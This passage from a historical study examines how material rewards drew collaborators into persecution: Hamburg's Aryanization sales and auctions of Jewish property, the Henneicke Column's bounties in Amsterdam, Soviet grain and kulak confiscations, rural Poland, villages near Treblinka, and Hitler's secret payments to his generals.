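Bajohr argues that Gauleiters used such favours to secure their followers' loyalty. There is good evidence that they intended this, but the effect is harder to establish. Many recipients had joined the party before it could offer them anything, and they resemble the convinced men in the invented town, who took the pay but would have come without it. The favours may have done more to keep them loyal to one patron than to make them National Socialists.

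The central government seldom stopped officials from taking what might have gone to the Treasury. No free press could expose them, party leaders expected loyalty from their men rather than financial accounts, and the victims could not complain to anyone. According to Bajohr, Claus Göttsche, who handled Jewish affairs for the Hamburg Gestapo, took more than RM 237,000 from the account that held the proceeds of auctioned Jewish belongings. Kleibl and Kiel cite a tax official's note from 1950 that records a transfer of about RM 189,000 to Göttsche's account shortly before Germany surrendered.

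### Who bought the firms

A buyer's profit depended heavily on how the estimators valued a firm. They could not count its reputation or its customers, because in the Nazi view a Jewish company had no goodwill. They usually valued stock at its bankruptcy price, about half of what it would fetch in the trade. At one jewellery shop they valued thousands of watches and gold pieces in two hours. An arbiter from the Chamber of Commerce told one buyer not to be stupid when offering him a firm for 10 to 15 percent of the value of its inventory.

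From February 1939 buyers also owed the state 70 percent of the difference between the official valuation and the price they had paid. Suppose a shop has stock worth RM 100,000 in the trade and a reputation worth another RM 50,000. The estimator values the shop at RM 50,000, counting half the value of the stock and nothing for the reputation. A buyer who pays that amount owes no tax and gains RM 100,000. If he forces the owner down to RM 30,000, he pays RM 14,000 in tax and gains RM 106,000. The lower price earns him only RM 6,000 more, and most of his profit comes from the low valuation.

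Bajohr sorted the buyers in some 300 sales of Hamburg firms by how they behaved.

| Buyers | Share | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthless profiteers | about 40% | Threatened owners with the Gestapo, had their passports taken away or broke contracts to get a lower price |
| Quiet profiteers | about 40% | Accepted the low official valuation and otherwise behaved as if in a normal sale |
| Sympathetic buyers | about 20% | Tried to pay a fair price, sometimes by hiding the extra in other items |

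The most ruthless buyers were often the owner's own employees. One got the lease on his Jewish employer's firm cancelled, secured a new one for himself, and then told his employer, "Now we want a chance to run the place." A few sympathetic buyers broke the law to pay a fair price. One smuggled Swiss watches and gold chains to Amsterdam and arranged for someone to carry the rest of the payment abroad in a suitcase.

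The proportions are approximate because most of the cases Bajohr cites come from postwar restitution files, where former owners had reason to stress the pressure they had faced, and buyers how decently they had behaved. But the files also hold contracts and valuations from the time, which neither side could easily alter.

A large proportion of the buyers were careerists, social climbers and young businessmen looking for a start. Others were party hangers-on in search of a living. Relatively few were established merchants, at least in Hamburg, though the historian Avraham Barkai holds that Germany's business establishment also exploited Aryanization unscrupulously. Some Hamburg merchants saw the government's seizure of a family's life's work as the start of a "brown Bolshevism" that might reach their own firms, and Bajohr doesn't think compassion held them back. In January 1939 Kaufmann told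 the Chamber of Commerce that he had heard of older gentlemen who wondered when their turn would come. He called the idea childish and promised that those who worked hard would stay as they were.

By then most of Hamburg's businessmen had changed their minds. The slump was over, and Hitler's foreign successes suggested that the regime would last. Hjalmar Schacht's resignation as economics minister in 1937 had also removed an obstacle to the policy. The Chamber asked the Economics Ministry to apply the harsher terms of 1938 to earlier sales, so that buyers could avoid paying the pensions and other sums they had promised the former owners. In early December 1938 officials closed more than 200 Jewish shops in Hamburg within a few days, and competitors gained customers without having to buy anything.

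Middlemen made money from the sales whether or not the buyers did. One lawyer, who was also president of an association against corruption, asked RM 30,000 to draw up the contract for the RM 200,000 sale of a fashion shop, explaining that his connections had made the deal possible. Many buyers did badly. Almost a third of Hamburg's Jewish-owned firms were exporters, and their Jewish trading partners abroad usually stopped doing business with the new owners. The war cut off most of the remaining trade, and Allied bombs destroyed more than half of the city's commercial firms in 1943. People buy on what they expect to gain, so these failures are weak evidence of why the buyers came forward.

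### Ideology and gain

Historians have disagreed about whether the policy was driven by profit. Marxist historians in East Germany blamed German finance capital. In their 1991 work on Vienna, Aly and Susanne Heim saw Aryanization as part of a plan to modernize an overcrowded economy. Bajohr rejects both explanations. He argues that the Nazis' aim was ideological, to drive Jews out of Germany, and that the desire for gain motivated the people who carried out the policy and shaped how they did it.

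The Hamburg evidence fits his view fairly well. A government interested only in money would have sold those 200 shops instead of closing them, and kept the export firms running to earn foreign currency. The transfer fee is mixed evidence. By taking 96 percent of emigrants' money, the state enriched itself, but it also made it harder for people it wanted to leave to enter other countries. Personal gain better explains details such as which party member got a certain villa and why an employee went to the authorities behind his employer's back.

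The prospect of buying a Jewish-owned shop cheaply did not cause the persecution, but it brought the state thousands of private helpers, who found the owners, reported them and pressed them to sell. Some of these helpers did work that officials would otherwise have had to do.

### Crates in the harbour

Few ordinary households could buy a firm, but they got a chance at Jewish property through the ports. Jewish emigrants shipped their belongings in lift vans, wooden containers the size of a small room, and most ships left from Hamburg or Bremen. When war broke out in September 1939, merchant shipping stopped and the crates stayed on the quays. The German Maritime Museum's *LostLift Database* puts the total in the two ports at 6,000 to 7,000 pieces of freight, from 4,000 to 5,000 families. Hamburg alone had between 3,000 and 4,000 containers. Many stood in the open, and people in the city called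 them *Judenkisten*, "Jew crates".

The authorities already knew what the crates contained, because emigrants had to list every object with its price and date of purchase, and customs officers watched the packing and sealed the crates. For things bought after 1933, emigrants also had to pay the Gold Discount Bank up to the purchase price again. The Gestapo justified seizing the crates on the grounds that an air raid could set the port on fire. Bajohr dates the systematic auctions in Hamburg from February 1941, but Kleibl and Kiel found a sale there in July 1940 and one in Bremen in April 1940.

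Three bailiffs and 18 auction houses sold the goods in Hamburg. Sorters first searched the crates for hidden jewellery and earned a finder's fee for what they found. In Bremen, sorters found the urn and gravestone of a family's dead daughter, which the city's Jewish cemetery took for burial. The Hamburg proceeds went into a Gestapo account at the Deutsche Bank. By the end of March 1943, the account held RM 7.2 million.

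Property from two other sources kept the auctions going almost daily until 1945. From autumn 1941 the tax administration sent the auctioneers furniture belonging to Jews whom the police had deported from Hamburg. Much more came from western Europe through the M-Aktion (*Möbel-Aktion*, or furniture operation). Officials under Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, first stole art in the West and then, as the deportations proceeded, emptied Jewish homes in France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. In 1942 alone ships brought Hamburg the contents of several thousand Dutch apartments, and by 1944 the railway had delivered 2,699 freight cars of Jewish belongings to the city.

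The auctions earned little compared with the taxes. The levy of November 1938 raised more than 150 times as much across the Reich as the sale of the harbour crates had by early 1943. But the levy went to the Treasury, while the auctions let people buy tables, coats and bed linen when shops had few to sell.

### Who came to the auctions

In March 1941 the Hamburg newspapers reported that the auctions would bring goods to as many people as possible at reasonable prices. People who had lost their homes in air raids, young married couples and Germans returning from abroad were supposed to have priority. Kaufmann told Göring in September 1942 that he had reserved all usable furniture for bombed-out families. The city's welfare office bought a stock of furniture and household goods. But according to Kleibl and Kiel, most buyers were apparently ordinary private customers outside the priority groups,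 along with many dealers.

The records also show public institutions as buyers, including the Gestapo, the tax administration and several museums. Libraries received books from the Gestapo free of charge. The Kunsthalle, Hamburg's main art museum, had government "special funds" for such purchases (Haug 2026, *Gelegenheitserwerbungen mit »Sondermitteln« im Jahr 1941*). In June 1941 it paid RM 5,700, before the buyer's premium, for a flower painting by Jan Brueghel the Elder.

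The auction house of Carl F. Schlüter usually sold emigrants' goods one household at a time, but it held back the more valuable pictures for special sales. One of these, on 24 September 1941, had 472 lots. In *Wem gehörten die Bilder?*, Kleibl (2026) matches 237 of them to 37 former owners. The known prices run from 20 pfennigs for a print to RM 8,100 for a painting of a village fair by the Dutch artist Joost Droochsloot, which the Kunsthalle bought. A lake scene by Gustave Courbet, listed under "Couzbet", sold for RM 50. Rosa and Bernhard Sekles had bought it for 104 marks in 1913, and in 2018 a Swiss auction house sold it for 150,000 francs. Kleibl has found the buyers of only 32 lots, and the 1941 buyer of the Courbet is still unknown.

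Bajohr's book on Hamburg is often cited as the source of an estimate of 100,000 buyers in and around the city. His article gives no total, but his other numbers allow a rough check. If 100,000 people had shared the RM 7.2 million spent on the harbour crates, each would have paid an average of RM 72. That seems too little, because dealers and museums paid hundreds or thousands and many customers must have come back. The loot from western Europe makes the estimate easier to accept. About 3,500 crates and 2,699 freight cars come to some 6,200 loads, not counting the shiploads from the Netherlands or the furniture of Hamburg's own Jews. Sixteen new buyers for each load would make about 100,000, roughly one for every 17 people in the city. A single household's goods could easily attract that many, but the same dealers may have turned up every week. The estimate is plausible but unproven.

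The bailiffs' minutes often name the buyer, the object and the price, so researchers could in principle count the buyers. The science news service idw reported that the LostLift project had recorded about 3,200 cases of robbery and 5,500 people, but those people include owners, shippers and auctioneers as well as buyers.

### Whether buying made people accomplices

Bajohr argues that the auctions turned broad parts of the population into accomplices in the regime's plunder. This could mean that buyers shared in the proceeds of a crime, that they knew this, or that their purchases tied them to the regime because they feared what would follow its defeat.

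The buyers shared in the proceeds. Photographs from the town of Hanau in the summer of 1942 show people queuing to bid, some of them looking delighted.

Most of the buyers could have known whose things they were buying. The crates had a nickname, and the auction notices referred to an official order. In the second half of 1942 Schlüter placed seven advertisements that openly mentioned Jewish property. On 28 September of that year his firm sold the furniture of a Jewish charity that had housed 27 poor families, and in the afternoon the contents of a Jewish old people's home. Buyers who knew that the owners were Jewish did not necessarily know whether they were still alive. A buyer in 1941 might have supposed, often rightly, that they were living in New York or London.

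A Hamburg librarian, Gertrud Seydelmann, described the sales in her memoirs. Someone had told her to go down to the port and fetch rugs, furniture, jewellery and furs for herself, but she wanted nothing to do with it. She wondered what would happen to the Germans because of what they had done. She told a few women whose husbands she knew to be Social Democrats where the shipments came from, and reminded them of the proverb that stolen goods never thrive. They listened to her. That she had to tell them suggests they either did not know or had avoided thinking about it.

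Her account dates from 1994, half a century after the events, and her statement that the owners had already gone to the gas chambers may partly reflect what she learned later. It is still useful because it describes a choice made with little fear, since she mentions no penalty for refusing the goods, only the danger of saying what she thought. F was therefore close to zero at the auctions, and people bid because they wanted the goods and felt too little guilt to stay away, though many may have felt none at all. A reviewer quoted on the website of Berghahn Books, which publishes the English edition of Bajohr's book, writes in summary that a large proportion of "Aryan" Germans came to see expropriation as legitimate and desirable. That belief would lower C without making anyone enthusiastic about the regime.

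The evidence that buying bound people to the regime is much weaker. An auction customer did not have to inform on anyone or join anything, and the state had no hold on her after the sale. If Germany was defeated, she stood to lose perhaps a wardrobe, while a man who had taken over his employer's shop stood to lose his living. Fear of the owners' return should therefore have been strongest among the buyers of firms. Yet Bajohr reports that the quiet profiteers were often bewildered when the former owners claimed their property back after 1945. If their surprise was genuine, they had not spent the war fearing this. Some called the restitution laws immoral and said they were the real victims, which suggests that they had never seen the purchase as a crime.

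Kleibl and Kiel note that owners or their descendants recovered auctioned household goods only in exceptional cases. West Germany paid compensation instead, usually after long proceedings in which officials bargained down the owners' valuations. Art in public collections was easier to find. Anna Löwengart, who had emigrated to Palestine in 1934, traced the Brueghel and two other paintings to the Kunsthalle. Haug thinks the museum must have known where they came from when it bought them. In 1950 its director offered her 27 prints and a watercolour if he could keep the Brueghel and one of the others. She refused, and by 1952 the museum had returned all three.

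## Paying by the head and sharing out what was seized

Some of the furniture that Hamburg's auctioneers sold came from Jewish homes in Amsterdam, where clerks had listed the contents down to the teacups before the removal vans arrived. In March 1943 the German police began paying men from the office that kept those lists for every Jew they caught. Bidders in Hamburg profited from a crime that others had committed, but the men in Amsterdam were paid only if they made an arrest, which made the payment a selective incentive in Olson's strictest sense. The Soviet government had linked reward to participation more loosely when it promised poor peasants a share of what it took from their neighbours.

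### The Henneicke Column

In mid-March 1943 German officials estimated that about 25,000 Jews in the Netherlands had fled or gone into hiding. According to TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke*, Wilhelm Harster, the German security police chief in the country, and two colleagues ordered police forces in the larger towns to form special squads, about 300 men in all. They also introduced a premium of 7.50 guilders for each person caught, which could double if the captive had broken a regulation.

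Amsterdam policemen could earn the per-head payment, and so could civilians working for the Central Office for Jewish Emigration, the German agency that ran the deportations. One group of these civilians belonged to the furniture office, whose detective branch had been tracing valuables that Jews had left with friends and neighbours. Many things disappeared before the removal firm could fetch them. Willi Lages, who was responsible for the Central Office, sacked the branch's chief and replaced him with Willem Henneicke, a 33-year-old former car mechanic with underworld contacts who had been trading in stolen Jewish property.

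Nearly all the staff came from the files of the regional employment office, which required only that recruits belong to the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. The journalist Ad van Liempt read their postwar prosecution files for a book that the Los Angeles Times covered in *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says*. He describes middle-aged family men, often unemployed or in low-end jobs, who volunteered for the work and knew that the people they caught would probably die.

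The hunters posed as friends or relatives to learn where people were hiding, and they used papers taken from one captive to find the next. They knocked out David Sanders's teeth to make him say where his children were. They also paid informers, but only a modest fee each, according to Joods Monument's *Kolonne Henneicke*. Another Joods Monument entry describes a tip that led two members of the Column to a basement at 61 Amstel, where they found eight people. At the standard rate, the two members earned 60 guilders between them.

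### What the premium came to

Van Liempt puts the men's basic pay at about 15 guilders a week, so each of the two men made two weeks' pay from the basement. He estimates that 8,000 to 9,000 people were turned in for cash, three times the earlier estimates. If the total was 8,500 over the 28 weeks from mid-March to the end of September, the whole operation was cheap.

| Cost | Sum | Guilders |
|---|---|---|
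| Premiums | 8,500 × 7.50 | 63,750 |
| Basic pay | 54 men × 15 × 28 weeks | 22,680 |
| Total | | 86,430 |

That is about 10 guilders for each person arrested, before the informers' fees. If every captive had counted as a violator, the premiums would have come to 127,500 guilders. Jan Grabowski, reviewing van Liempt's *Hitler's Bounty Hunters* (2005), notes that the occupiers paid the premiums from a fund of money already taken from Jews.

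The average member would have earned about 42 guilders a week in premiums, nearly three times his basic pay. This figure is probably too high, because other people could also claim the premium. Joods Monument's *Kopgeld* ("head money") attributes the 8,500 arrests to the scheme as a whole, although most accounts attribute them all to the Column.

Accounts also differ on the size of the Column. Van Liempt counted 54 members. In the Nationaal Archief's *Op zoveel ellende was ik niet voorbereid* (I was not prepared for so much misery), he says that there were thirty men at first and fifty later. TweedeWereldoorlog.nl's *Betrayer's Bounty* gives 25 full-time staff and about as many helpers. These figures are roughly consistent if 54 includes everyone who ever belonged to the group. Pinchas Bar Efrat's later research in the Dutch archives, reported by The Times of Israel, found as many as 80 hunters,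 perhaps because he used a broader definition of membership.

Bar Efrat also says that the premium began at 5 guilders, rose to 7.50 and reached 40 towards the end of the war. For the Column's months 7.50 is the safer figure, since a surviving 1943 receipt records a payment of five times 7.50 guilders, and the Column no longer existed when the rate reached 40. He can hardly be right that 5 guilders was a week's pay for an unskilled labourer. Adult labourers in Dutch industry generally earned more than 20 guilders a week by then, and a married man on poor relief in Amsterdam got well over 5. At 7.50 guilders, one arrest paid about as much as two days of unskilled work, so nobody could live well on one arrest a week.

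### Greed or hatred

Van Liempt names both greed and hatred of Jews as the men's motives. Part of the evidence for greed is that they had been living on unemployment benefit and, according to TracesOfWar, were all fairly prosperous soon after the premium came in. Their work also changed with the pay. According to Grabowski's review, the catchers mostly looked for hidden belongings in the first months, and from March 1943 they looked almost only for people.

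This comes close to the first test in the opening section, which compares the same group before and after a change in the rate. The same men are unlikely to have hated Jews more in April than in February. But their superiors started a general manhunt in the same weeks, so part of the change may have come from orders. The comparison also shows only where the men directed their effort, since most of them had already agreed to help rob deported families.

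Some of what the Column did made little financial sense. The premium was 7.50 guilders whatever the victim's age, yet members travelled for days to seize a three-year-old girl, Floortje Citroen, whom the SS gassed at Sobibor. They may have hoped to find other people or valuables. If not, they worked several days for a single premium, when a tip about a full basement in Amsterdam would have paid far more.

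Party membership is weaker evidence of hatred than it looks, because the NSB roughly tripled in size after the German invasion and many of the newcomers wanted a job or protection. Membership does show that the employment office chose men who were both poor and at least willing to call themselves Nazis. A historian who studies only these men therefore cannot separate financial need from Nazi conviction as motives. Fear probably mattered least, since the men were volunteers, though in 1943 a post with the occupier may also have spared a man from forced labour in Germany.

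In Belgium, by comparison, nobody seems to have paid by the head. *Besatzung, Kollaboration, Holocaust* (Hürter and Zarusky, 2008) summarizes Insa Meinen's research on a German currency police unit there, whose job was to find gold and foreign money. Its customs officers went well beyond that job and had many Jews arrested and deported, including people who owned nothing. So officials on an ordinary salary could be just as eager, with nothing to gain but their superiors' good opinion.

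The premium can explain only a small part of why the Germans deported a larger proportion of Jews from the Netherlands than from Belgium or France, though David Barnouw of the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation told the Los Angeles Times that van Liempt's findings could help explain the difference. The 8,500 are about 8 percent of the 108,000 Dutch Jews whom the Germans forced from their homes. For most of the others the occupiers needed no bounty hunters, because Dutch registry officials had recorded the Jewish population so completely that the police could find people at their addresses. In his chapter in the same collection, Christoph Kreutzmüller holds those officials partly responsible for the high number of deaths.

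The premium mattered for catching people whom officials could no longer find through the population register. Fifty-odd men with no police training helped to catch about a third of them in little more than six months. Officials could easily count the captives, and hunters could hardly invent any, because the hunters handed them over at one Amsterdam theatre, the Hollandsche Schouwburg, and officials could check in the register who was Jewish.

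The Column's members also stole from Jews, keeping property that the Germans regarded as their own. Lages had dismissed Henneicke's predecessor for the same offence. Dries Riphagen, an Amsterdam gangster who worked with the Column, offered to look after Jews' jewellery until the end of the war, kept it and then reported the owners to the German security service. A hidden necklace could be worth far more than the premium of 7.50 guilders a head. The Germans may have tolerated the theft because it cost them less than a higher premium would have done, though the SS took some of its own men to court for stealing. When the Column broke up on 1 October 1943, its leaders went back to looking for hidden goods.

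Almost everything known about the men's motives comes from Dutch investigations after the war. Grabowski's one serious criticism of van Liempt's book is its narrow range of sources, and he would have liked van Liempt to compare the investigation files with wartime records. In court the hunters had strong reasons to present themselves as poor men who needed work. Judges passed many death sentences, but the authorities commuted almost all of them, and most of the convicted men were free by 1960.

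### A quarter of the neighbour's grain

In January 1928 Soviet cities were running short of bread because peasants would not sell grain at the state's low prices. Stalin travelled to Siberia and told officials to prosecute kulaks who held back surpluses, under an article of the criminal code that punished speculation. The courts would confiscate the grain, and poor peasants would get a quarter of it, at the low state price or as a long-term loan.

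Officials wanted the poor to reveal where their richer neighbours had hidden their stocks. But the share went to the poor of the village, so someone who kept quiet could receive as much as an informer. If a court seized eight tonnes from one household and divided two tonnes among twenty poor families, for example, each family would get 100 kilograms, whether or not it had informed.

By Olson's reasoning, a village may still be small enough for someone to inform, since 100 kilograms of rye would have mattered to a hungry family in spring. But informing was risky, because poor peasants often borrowed a horse or seed from the people they were supposed to expose, and everyone in the village was likely to find out who had talked.

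Two years later the government made the reward even more collective. A decree of 1 February 1930 let regional authorities confiscate the property of kulak households wherever they were collectivizing agriculture. After settling the family's debts to the state, they passed its animals, tools and buildings to the new collective farm. The farm recorded their value as the membership shares of the poor peasants and labourers who joined, so a man with nothing could become a full member. But he could not take the confiscated animals home, and he got his share for joining the farm, whether or not he had helped to evict the owner.

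The people who carried out the confiscations often found a more direct reward. The American political scientist Merle Fainsod read the party archive of the Smolensk region, which the German army had captured, for *Smolensk under Soviet Rule* (1958). He found secret police reports of brigades that ate and drank whatever they found in the houses, on the principle that it all belonged to them now. Some pulled warm clothes and boots off the owners and their children. The party leadership condemned such looting, which kept goods from the collective farm. But for an individual activist in winter, a coat was a far better selective incentive than a share in the farm's livestock.

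False reports were a much bigger problem in the Soviet scheme than in the Dutch one. No register listed the kulaks. Officials had rough criteria and targets for the number of households, and a neighbour's grudge or an activist's wish for a good pair of boots could decide who counted as rich. Brigades seized the belongings of many families of moderate means. In March 1930 Stalin publicly blamed local officials for going too far, and over the following months the authorities returned property to some of the victims. Other households had sold their belongings or slaughtered their animals before the brigades came, which left less to share out.

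The offer did not win over the countryside. In *Peasant Rebels under Stalin* (1996), the historian Lynne Viola uses police reports to document more than 13,000 disturbances in 1930, many of them attempts to stop the removal of neighbours. The party had sent thousands of urban workers into the villages that winter because it did not trust local people to do the job. Some poor peasants did join in eagerly, perhaps because they wanted the property, believed in the cause, or feared that anyone who held back would be the next to lose his house. The government appealed to all three motives in the same few weeks.

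### Bounties and blackmail in occupied Poland

In the Polish countryside the Germans paid in kind. Grabowski's *Hunt for the Jews* (2013) describes how Jews who had escaped the clearing of the ghettos tried to survive among the villagers of one rural county, Dąbrowa Tarnowska. Someone who gave up a Jew might receive vodka, the victim's clothes or sugar, which was valuable in villages where the occupiers took much of the harvest.

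Here the reward came with a threat that the men in Amsterdam did not face. From October 1941 the Germans punished Poles who helped Jews with death, and they held villagers responsible for reporting strangers. A farmer who discovered a family in his barn could gain a little sugar by reporting them and risked his own family by keeping silent. In the terms of the opening section, F was very large, so we can infer little from his decision about what the sugar was worth to him. Historians still disagree about how much of the villagers' conduct to attribute to German terror. Tomasz Frydel, for example, attributes more to it than Grabowski does.

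In Warsaw, where some 3,000 to 4,000 people acted as blackmailers and informers, private extortion probably paid better than any bounty. A blackmailer had a reason to leave his victim alive and keep extorting money for as long as the victim could pay. Once the money ran out, the German bounty gave the blackmailer a reason to turn the victim in. It also made his threat to do so more believable from the start.

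### Houses near Treblinka

Many people gained from murdered Jews' property without arresting or betraying anyone. Franz Horváth found that in Northern Transylvania, which Hungary took back from Romania in 1940, the prospect of Jewish property gave Hungarian officials and much of the population a particular incentive to collaborate, on top of antisemitism and a wish for compensation for their losses under Romanian rule. In *The Death Camp Eldorado*, Volha Charnysh and Evgeny Finkel (2017) studied how such gains affected people afterwards.

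They chose Treblinka, north-east of Warsaw, where the Germans murdered nearly a million Jews. Local people traded with the guards, and after the war some of them dug through the ashes for gold and jewellery. Charnysh explains the choice of camp in *Quantitative social science and the Holocaust*, an essay on the political economy blog Broadstreet. The Germans built Treblinka in a secluded rural district where no Jews had lived. They did not employ local Poles there, and there was little commemoration at the site for decades afterwards. A village's distance from the camp should therefore have had little to do with its wealth or politics before 1942.

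*The Death Camp Eldorado* compares rural communities within 50 kilometres of the camp, using 55 communities for housing and 57 for votes. It measures how many homes dated from the first decades after the war, how many had metal roofs by 1988 (a sign of money in the countryside) and how people voted in 2001. A new party, the League of Polish Families, campaigned in that election by denying that Poles had murdered their Jewish neighbours in the town of Jedwabne in 1941. The coefficients in the *Online Appendix to The Death Camp Eldorado* can be used to compare a community 10 kilometres from the camp with one 50 kilometres away, after adjusting for things such as the distance to a railway or a city.

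| Outcome | Average within 50 km | Estimated lead of the nearer community |
|---|---|---|
| Homes built in the first postwar decades | 47% | about 5.5 points |
| Homes with metal roofs, 1988 | 32% | about 19 points |
| Vote for the League, 2001 | 11% | about 4 points |

Communities nearer the camp did not have more schooling, higher taxable incomes or more private firms than those farther away. People there seem to have put their gains into houses, which brought no wider prosperity.

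The results are plausible, but the sample is small and some of the checks are weak. The roof effect fades when Charnysh and Finkel extend the area to 70 kilometres. They also drew imaginary camps at the other three corners of the railway junction near Treblinka, where distance should not predict the vote, but at one of them it still does, faintly. They reply that this spot lies closest to the station, where villagers sold water at enormous prices to Jews locked in waiting trains. That may well be true, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. The appendix also prints figures for the first and third imaginary camps that are identical to the last decimal. This looks like a copying error, so the test may rest on two sites.

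The vote can also be read another way. In 1997 support for the right-wing coalition that included the League's forerunners did not depend on distance from the camp. The authors take this as evidence that the region did not simply lean to the right, and that the quarrel over Jedwabne brought out the difference between places nearer to the camp and those farther away. But in 2005, when that quarrel had died down, the League's vote fell with distance about as steeply as in 2001, though the estimate is too uncertain to count as a finding.

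Charnysh says that she and Finkel proposed two reasons for the vote but directly tested neither. Families living in houses built with Jewish property may have feared claims for its return. They may also have found it easier to live with what they had if they thought badly of the victims. The gain would then have produced the belief, as Przeworski suspected of people who collaborate for a salary. Two later studies found more support for the far right near former concentration camps in Germany, which the researchers explain without any transfer of property. Other researchers dispute one of those studies because its result shrinks or reverses when they compare only places within the same state.

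Election returns also cannot show who took what. A family that dug for gold and a neighbour who refused to touch it are counted in the same community total, and both may have moved away or died by 2001. The study provides even less evidence about why anyone helped to catch Jews during the war, because the diggers came after the killing and nobody had hired them.

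## Hitler's gifts of money and land to his generals

The evidence on Hitler's generals is far more precise than the election returns from villages near Treblinka, because the Reich Chancellery, which ran his government business, filed records of their gifts by name. Historians can therefore compare the date of a payment with what the commander did before and after it. *Black Marks* (Goda 2000) connects the secret payments with the near absence of resistance among the highest officers. Gerd Ueberschär and Winfried Vogel had published many of the documents a year earlier in *Dienen und Verdienen* (serving and earning). *Hitler's Willing Carpetbaggers* (Scheben 2000) reviews their book and accepts its main conclusion, that Hitler tried to buy his elite's loyalty and that most of them were willing to sell it.

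### The fund and the monthly payments

The German president traditionally had a small budget, about RM 150,000 a year, to help people in hardship. Parliament checked the spending and the finance minister countersigned it. Hitler took over the president's powers in 1934, and both controls disappeared under him. By 1944 the budget had grown to RM 40 million, which he could spend as he liked. Hans-Heinrich Lammers, the head of the Chancellery, handled the payments.

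From April 1936 ministers and senior civil servants drew a monthly sum from the fund, officially as compensation for expenses. The heads of the armed services began to draw it in 1938, when Hitler gave them ministerial rank, and after mid-1940 almost all senior commanders received money from it. Party bosses such as Kaufmann in Hamburg had funds of their own. The Soviet leadership also paid its officials secret cash supplements.

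Field marshals and grand admirals received RM 4,000 a month, and colonel generals and their naval equivalents RM 2,000.

| RM a year | Field marshal | Colonel general |
|---|---|---|
| Official salary | 26,000 | 24,000 |
| Tax-free wartime supplement | 4,800 | 3,600 |
| Hitler's payment, tax-free | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| Total | 78,800 | 51,600 |

Scheben writes that the secret payment exceeded the monthly pay of even field marshals and colonel generals. It was nearly double a field marshal's pay and equal to a colonel general's salary before tax. According to the figures he quotes, a first lieutenant took home RM 230 a month and a skilled worker earned about RM 120. Infantrymen who cleared landmines got an extra RM 1 a day for the danger.

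The scheme cost the state very little. Using round numbers, payments to 20 field marshals and 50 colonel generals would have totaled RM 2.16 million a year. Even Hitler's entire fund was less than 1% of what the state spent on soldiers' families.

### Cheques, forests and a wedding present

The larger gifts followed no fixed scale. A minister or senior commander could expect about RM 250,000 on his sixtieth or sixty-fifth birthday, nearly ten years' salary for a field marshal. General Hans-Valentin Hube got RM 50,000 when he married. The recipients paid no tax on these sums, although the wartime tax on such transfers could reach 65 percent, which would have reduced a gift of RM 250,000 to RM 87,500. Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the armed forces high command, put RM 250,000 towards a forest worth three times as much, which the authorities had undervalued.

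Hitler gave gifts to civilians as well as officers. One volume of the Bundesarchiv's *Gewährung von Dotationen und anderen Zuwendungen durch den Reichskanzler*, the Chancellery's file on gifts from Hitler, covers 1941 and 1942. It lists Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder and a painting for Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch. It also lists a family in Wildschütz, for having five children in 16 months. Hitler made these gifts at his own discretion, outside any salary scale.

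Brauchitsch had depended on Hitler's generosity since 1938, when he wanted a divorce to marry a younger woman, an ardent Nazi. Hitler had the state pay the settlement, said to be between RM 80,000 and RM 250,000. That year he also put Brauchitsch in command of the army.

### What Lammers told them

Before an officer's first payment, Lammers explained the terms to him in person. By Goda's account, he told recipients that future payments would depend on their loyalty to Hitler, who could withdraw the money as easily as he had granted it. He also told them to keep quiet about the payments and to put as little as possible in writing.

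The payments ran for life, even if a general lost his command. When Hitler removed Field Marshal Fedor von Bock from his post in December 1941, Bock promptly asked Hitler's adjutant, Rudolf Schmundt, whether he would lose the money too. In the last months of the war, Field Marshals Manstein, List, Küchler and Weichs kept sending Lammers new bank details as the Allies advanced.

Open opposition to Hitler ended the payments. Friedrich Paulus was still paid after he lost the Battle of Stalingrad and the Soviets captured him early in 1943. The payments stopped when the regime learned that he had denounced Hitler on Soviet radio. This is usually dated to August 1943, but Paulus first spoke out publicly in August 1944, so the date must be wrong if the broadcast was the reason. On the 1944 list of recipients, someone crossed out Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben and others connected with the 20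 July attempt on Hitler's life. The Chancellery also stopped paying the families of Günther von Kluge and Erwin Rommel. Scheben says that Rommel never received anything, but probably means the large gifts and not the monthly sum.

A commander who failed in battle, even one who lost an army, could keep his allowance as long as he did not turn against Hitler.

### Guderian's estate

Hitler dismissed the tank commander Heinz Guderian in December 1941 for withdrawing without permission. Early in 1943 Guderian learned that he could have an estate in occupied Poland and only had to say whose land he wanted. He made several trips to look for one and had to bargain with the SS, which wanted some of the same properties. He chose Deipenhof, a 937-hectare estate worth RM 1.24 million, or almost 52 years of a colonel general's salary, and the family who owned it had to leave.

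According to Goda, Guderian's doubts about Hitler as a military leader, which he had voiced since late 1941, then suddenly ceased. Goebbels called him "a glowing and unqualified follower of the Führer" in his diary. Guderian had opposed the planned offensive at Kursk, but instead of openly criticizing it with his usual bluntness, he asked Goebbels to talk Hitler out of it. He knew of the July 1944 plot but neither joined nor reported it, and he spent the day of the attempt at Deipenhof. Afterwards he sat on the court that expelled the accused officers from the army so that the Nazi People's Court could try them. In January 1945 the Red Army overran the estate, and by Goda's account Guderian only then began to contradict Hitler openly again. Hitler dismissed him in March.

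If the sequence is right, it is unusually good evidence, because Guderian's conduct changed when the reward arrived and changed back when he lost it. But in 1943 Hitler also recalled him after fourteen months without a command and made him inspector general of armoured troops, which may have mattered more to an ambitious soldier than 937 hectares of land. His caution over Kursk is also hard to attribute to owning Deipenhof, since he may still have been negotiating for an estate that spring. At most, the prospect of one could have restrained him.

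The claim that Guderian quarrelled with Hitler because he had lost his estate is weaker still. The eastern front collapsed in January 1945, which gave any chief of the general staff reason enough to quarrel with Hitler. In his memoirs, Guderian describes a furious argument with him on 9 January over reports of Soviet strength, before the offensive that cost him the estate had begun. He also claims to have urged Hitler in person, in May 1943, to give up the attack at Kursk. Guderian wrote these memoirs to defend his reputation, so neither story is conclusive, but both contradict the claim that the gift silenced him.

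### Leeb and the killings at Kaunas

Field Marshal Wilhelm Ritter von Leeb was explicitly reminded of the money after he complained about murder. Leeb commanded Army Group North in the invasion of the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1941 SS units and Lithuanian auxiliaries massacred Jews at Kaunas, in his area. Leeb thought the killing of Jewish men justified but that of women and children perhaps excessive, and he sent mildly critical reports. By Goda's account, Schmundt told him that he had no business objecting and should cooperate with the SS, then asked whether he appreciated his monthly payments and reminded him that Hitler planned to give him RM 250,000 for his birthday in September.

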